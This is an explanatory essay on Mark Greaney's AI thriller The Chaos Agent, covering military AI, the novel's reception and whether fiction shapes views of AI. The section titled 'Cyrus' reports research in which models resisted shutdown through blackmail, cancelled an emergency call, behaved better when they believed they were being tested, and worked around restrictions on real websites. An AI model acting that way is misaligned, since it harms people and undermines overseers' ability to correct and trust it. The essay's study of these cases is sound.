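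Neither experiment included human players, who might also launch missiles if they knew that nobody would die. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between America and China. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive. This gives Greaney some support, though rather less than he claimed.

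He was wrong about Google, because Project Maven, the Pentagon project that its staff refused to work on, continued after their protest. The project began in 2017. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it in 2018, some resigned, and the company let its contract expire the following year. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own budget line.

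The protesters also understood the project better than he acknowledges. The journalist Katrina Manson, quoted in Goodreads' *Project Maven Quotes*, recounts that Google signed up after hearing that Maven had "nothing to do with autonomous weapons". Manson found that the Pentagon later tried to build Maven's algorithms into drones, so that the drones could select and kill targets by themselves. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to work on weapons, and the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

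### Cyrus

Greaney told Cooper that AI can act in ways nobody taught it, and there's now plenty of evidence for this. Anthropic ran the best-known test to see what a model would do if its employer planned to replace it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave each of 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and the job of handling email at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

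In a harsher version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Most of the models canceled the automatic call for help at least some of the time, though nobody had told them to protect themselves or to harm anyone. This looks very much like the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

The researchers acknowledged that they had designed the scenario to leave the model little to do besides blackmail. A model that reads about an affair, a deadline and a way to stop the man responsible may just be continuing the plot, as a reader of thrillers could. But in one of their checks, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This result counts against that explanation, and is what we'd expect if the model behaved better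 when it thought it was being graded.

Training can reduce the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model trained to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits. Hinton's safeguards might also have looked good in tests before the soldiers came.

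AI has also misbehaved outside simulated offices. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had met a restriction and worked around it when it should have stopped. In one case a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. They marked it as spam, but were annoyed that they weren't told about it for two months. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but took its internal evaluations off the live internet.

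Cyrus also gets past restrictions, but it then pursues one purpose through a whole campaign, hiring killers in several countries, concealing what it is from everyone who works for it and murdering the staff who could expose it. In Anthropic's experiments, a model made one bad choice in a story that led straight to it. On the websites, Claude was trying to finish a task and was careless about the limits. Neither model formed a lasting plan against people, and neither had money, hired gunmen or an army of robots. People could give an AI most of those resources, so their absence offers less protection than it may seem to. The absence of a lasting plan is the more important difference, but it's also harder to check, because an AI that had one would have reason to hide it.

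In an interview with Belsky published on 22 February 2024, Greaney said that, as far as he knew, the things in the book weren't happening yet, but "I don't think we're more than two years away from it existing." He was about right about the machines, though the robot dogs and the bombers already existed when he said it. A drone that picks its own targets probably existed by the end of the two years. There is still no public sign of an AI like Cyrus. Greaney also said that the average citizen might never know, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. But five days after the two years ended, the American government was punishing an AI company for refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, which suggests that the government didn't already have something like Cyrus.

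## How was the book received, and can such a thriller change what people think about AI?

*The Chaos Agent* entered the New York Times lists dated 10 March 2024 at number five in combined print and e-book fiction and number ten in hardcover fiction. It was the eighth Gray Man novel to make a top ten. According to the Bestseller Observatory, an archive of the charts, it stayed on the hardcover list for only that week, which is what you'd expect if loyal readers buy each new volume as soon as it appears. The AI plot doesn't seem to have brought Greaney a large new audience. Two years later his fifteenth Gray Man book, in which the threat is an assassin called Whetstone, stood at number four in the New York Times' *Hardcover Fiction Bestsellers* (2026), though chart positions also depend on what else comes out that week.

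By June 2026, 14,581 people had rated the novel on Goodreads, giving it an average of 4.46 out of five. About 89 percent gave it four or five stars, and 2 percent gave it one or two. But this is the thirteenth Gray Man book, and people who dislike the series will usually have stopped reading it long before this one. Free copies may also have raised the average, since in eight of the first thirty reviews shown on Goodreads, the reviewer thanks the publisher or author for one or mentions receiving an advance copy. Although the average is good evidence that Greaney pleased his followers, it is weak evidence of what they thought about AI.

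### The critics

The harshest reviews came from two trade publications, which disagreed about the AI. Publishers Weekly called the novel formulaic and "mediocre at best", with a "slapdash and contrived" plot, but thought the "chilling" question of the race to arm AI was the best thing in it. Kirkus Reviews said Greaney had "jumped the shark" with the premise, meaning that the series had resorted to something absurd, but called him "a terrific action writer" who could do with less gore.

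The favourable reviews came mostly from people who read a lot of thrillers. Ryan Steck, a thriller writer who runs The Real Book Spy, noted that many novelists were then writing about AI, and found Greaney's idea of how someone might weaponise it the most fascinating and terrifying of all. He called the book a contender for the year's best thriller. Webb, reviewing it for Criminal Element, called it "believable" and predicted that readers wouldn't easily forget its message. G. Robert Frazier, writing for Chapter 16, a publication of Humanities Tennessee in Greaney's home state, said that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, suddenly seemed "hauntingly real".

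The Unseen Library gave the novel five stars but agreed with much of the criticism of it. The reviewer found the plot wildly over the top, some of the twists predictable and the dialogue at times "a little robotic", but was fascinated by the scenes in which characters lecture one another about AI weapons. Kristine, a devoted fan on Goodreads, however, found that the information dumps and the large number of scientists made the story confusing in places.

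Length was the most common complaint on Goodreads, even from readers who admired the book. One reader noted that the original James Bond novels ran to about 160 pages. Another, Andrea, thought a good editor could have halved the book and wondered whether we need to know the wall colours of every room. Pierre Tassé liked the novel but gave it four stars instead of five because of the long fights.

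Kristine's objection to the plot is more interesting, because it concerns what the AI can do. The drones recognise faces almost instantly across whole cities and overhear conversations, yet Court and Zoya keep escaping them. She also found it an unbelievable coincidence that the robots attack the house in Tulum when all the right people are inside. Cyrus's surveillance is only as effective as the plot needs it to be. This matters little in a chase, but it means a reader can't learn much from the book about how hard it would be to hide from such a system.

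### A warning or another *Terminator*?

Six of those thirty Goodreads reviewers mention *Terminator* or Skynet, and they disagree about the resemblance. One fan had waited all year for the book and thought it was too much like science fiction: "Terminator .01. Yuck." Another compared part of the plot to *Terminator Salvation*, called the writing weak and gave it two stars. The other four enjoyed the novel. Todd wrote that Skynet "is inevitable", and Joseph wondered whether the original film had been visionary.

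Many readers who didn't mention the films took the story as a warning. John, who reviewed an advance copy, called it a "timely warning" and liked the detail about how AI might take over defence systems and manipulate people. Jeremy Peers enjoyed it just as much but didn't know whether to believe any of it, and said he was sceptical until events proved him wrong.

One reader compared the book with the experience of an acquaintance whose construction firm had tried using AI for civil engineering. When the engineers checked the work, they found that the AI had made it up. The danger in the novel is nearly the opposite, because Cyrus is frighteningly good at its job. The reader still found Cyrus the scariest thing in the story, and he seems to have treated both cases as reasons not to put AI in charge of anything important.

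People who campaign about AI risk have mixed feelings about such comparisons. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity, recalled that every early article about the group's work on AI had a Terminator in it. The magazine calls the Terminator the group's persistent foe. Killer robots attract attention, but they also give sceptics an easy reason to dismiss the warnings.

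### Do such stories change opinions?

No source shows that *The Chaos Agent* has changed public opinion or any government's policy, and nobody seems to have tested whether it has. The closest evidence is readers' own reports. The Unseen Library's reviewer, for example, reported coming away with "a healthy respect and fear" of military AI. That may well be true, but we don't know what the reviewer thought beforehand or whether the fear lasted.

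Bode and colleagues wrote in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024) that we know "relatively little" about whether stories about AI influence the public. One of the few experiments concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which also appear in the novel. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published it in 2018 and summarised it on the politics site Good Authority. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to scare people. Young and Carpenter wanted to know whether that would work.

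They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. To test the phrase "killer robots", they compared attitudes when the questions used it and when they didn't. To test the films, they asked everyone which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind when they gave their opinions, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. The exception was the most devoted science fiction viewers, who were more opposed to the weapons and whose opposition was stronger with the reminder.

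People who already distrust machines may enjoy watching them go wrong, so the link between heavy viewing and opposition doesn't show that the films caused the opposition. The extra effect of the reminder is better evidence because the researchers controlled who got it, but it rests on a small part of the sample. Nobody in the experiment watched or read a story, so we can't infer much from it about how a 560-page novel might affect somebody who has never thought about the subject. The study is more useful as evidence against the idea that films explain why so many Americans oppose these weapons. When Young and Carpenter asked people for their reasons, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections.

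Surveys of viewers disagree on whether science fiction is associated with more or less support for AI. Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that people who consumed more science fiction tended to be more supportive of AI, perhaps because people who like technology also like stories about it. Bo, Marof and Zaremohzzabieh (2025), in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, reviewed nine studies and concluded that negative portrayals have a significant influence, with fear and distrust among the main themes. A Hungarian review of English-language research, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, found that the effect is complex and depends heavily on context. The Hungarian review's conclusion fits the mixed results better, and nine studies are a small basis for the other review's conclusion.

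The evidence that reading can change minds is stronger for nonfiction. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. The packet given to 97 of them contained published warnings about catastrophic risks, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. These readers also had less faith in safety testing. The corresponding ratio was about 37 to one, but the questions on that subject differed before and after the reading, which may account for some of the change.

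The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the fear at the centre of Greaney's plot. The other participants read neutral explanations of AI, some worded as though the software could think and decide, and others in plainer terms. The wording made little or no difference. Making an AI sound like a person may therefore matter less than what the text claims it will do. This is relevant to Greaney's book because its AI passes for a human client for hundreds of pages.

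A thriller could have less effect than those articles because its readers know that the author made up the events, and most of them read it for Court Gentry. It could also have more effect, because readers spend far longer with it (the audiobook lasts seventeen and a half hours) and may argue with it less while they're absorbed in the story. Fiction can change political attitudes in the short run. PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence* summarises three experiments by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, in which dystopian stories increased support for radical and even violent political action. Those experiments concerned politics rather than AI. To test the effect of Greaney's novel, a researcher could give some people *The Chaos Agent* and others an earlier Gray Man book, and question everyone again a month later.

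Stories may also affect what people can imagine, even when they don't believe them. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. Fifty mentioned science fiction unprompted. Many thought first of *Terminator*, and one said it had influenced him although he had never seen it. The students easily described terrible futures with wars and machine dictatorships, but when asked for a wonderful future, they tended to suggest things like a better robot vacuum cleaner.

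Yet few of them expected the wars to happen. Most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously, and they tended to put the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like a film plot. The sample was small and young, and asking people for the worst possible future is likely to prompt answers that resemble films, but the fan who wrote "Yuck" had much the same reaction. Greaney has an advantage over *Terminator* because he sets his story in the present, on golf courses and in holiday towns, and tells interviewers that the machines exist. His readers therefore have less reason to think the problem is generations away.

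### Presidents and thrillers

A story that leaves most of the public unmoved could still matter if someone in power sees it. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press report (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), describes him watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

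Reed's "already" is important because Biden had other reasons to worry about AI. His cabinet and his science advisers had each discussed it at two meetings, and he had seen fake pictures of himself and heard software clone a voice. He met campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film reached cinemas. Boak and O'Brien attribute his interest in labelling AI-generated material to the fakes. Other outlets exaggerated the anecdote as they repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain had "helped inspire" the order, and The A.V. Club went further with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible*. Reed's account supports only the claim that the film added to worries Biden already had.

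Tom Clancy, Greaney's former co-author, provides a Cold War precedent. The Independent's *Ronald Reagan 'prepared for historic Cold War meeting'* describes a secret British memo from around the time of Reagan's 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, in which the president recommends Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* to Margaret Thatcher for its picture of Soviet intentions. Members of Congress cited Clancy too. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), a politics blog, discusses research by J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who argue that people blend fact and fiction into "synthetic experiences" and then draw on these much as they would on real ones. This is a plausible account of how a busy politician might use a thriller, but Reagan had distrusted Moscow for decades before he read the novel, so it is hard to know what the book added.

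The film that Biden watched has much in common with *The Chaos Agent*, which came out seven months later. Military.com's *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) describes its villain, the Entity, as a Russian-made AI that turns on its creators and sinks a submarine with everyone on board. Like Cyrus, it uses human agents, and governments want to own it. But the Entity is an escaped state weapon that works mainly by deception, corrupting the digital information everybody relies on, whereas Cyrus belongs to a businessman, hires gunmen and builds an army. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government. That rule has more to do with people like Anton Hinton than with a state weapon like the Entity, which is another reason to doubt that the film had much influence on it.
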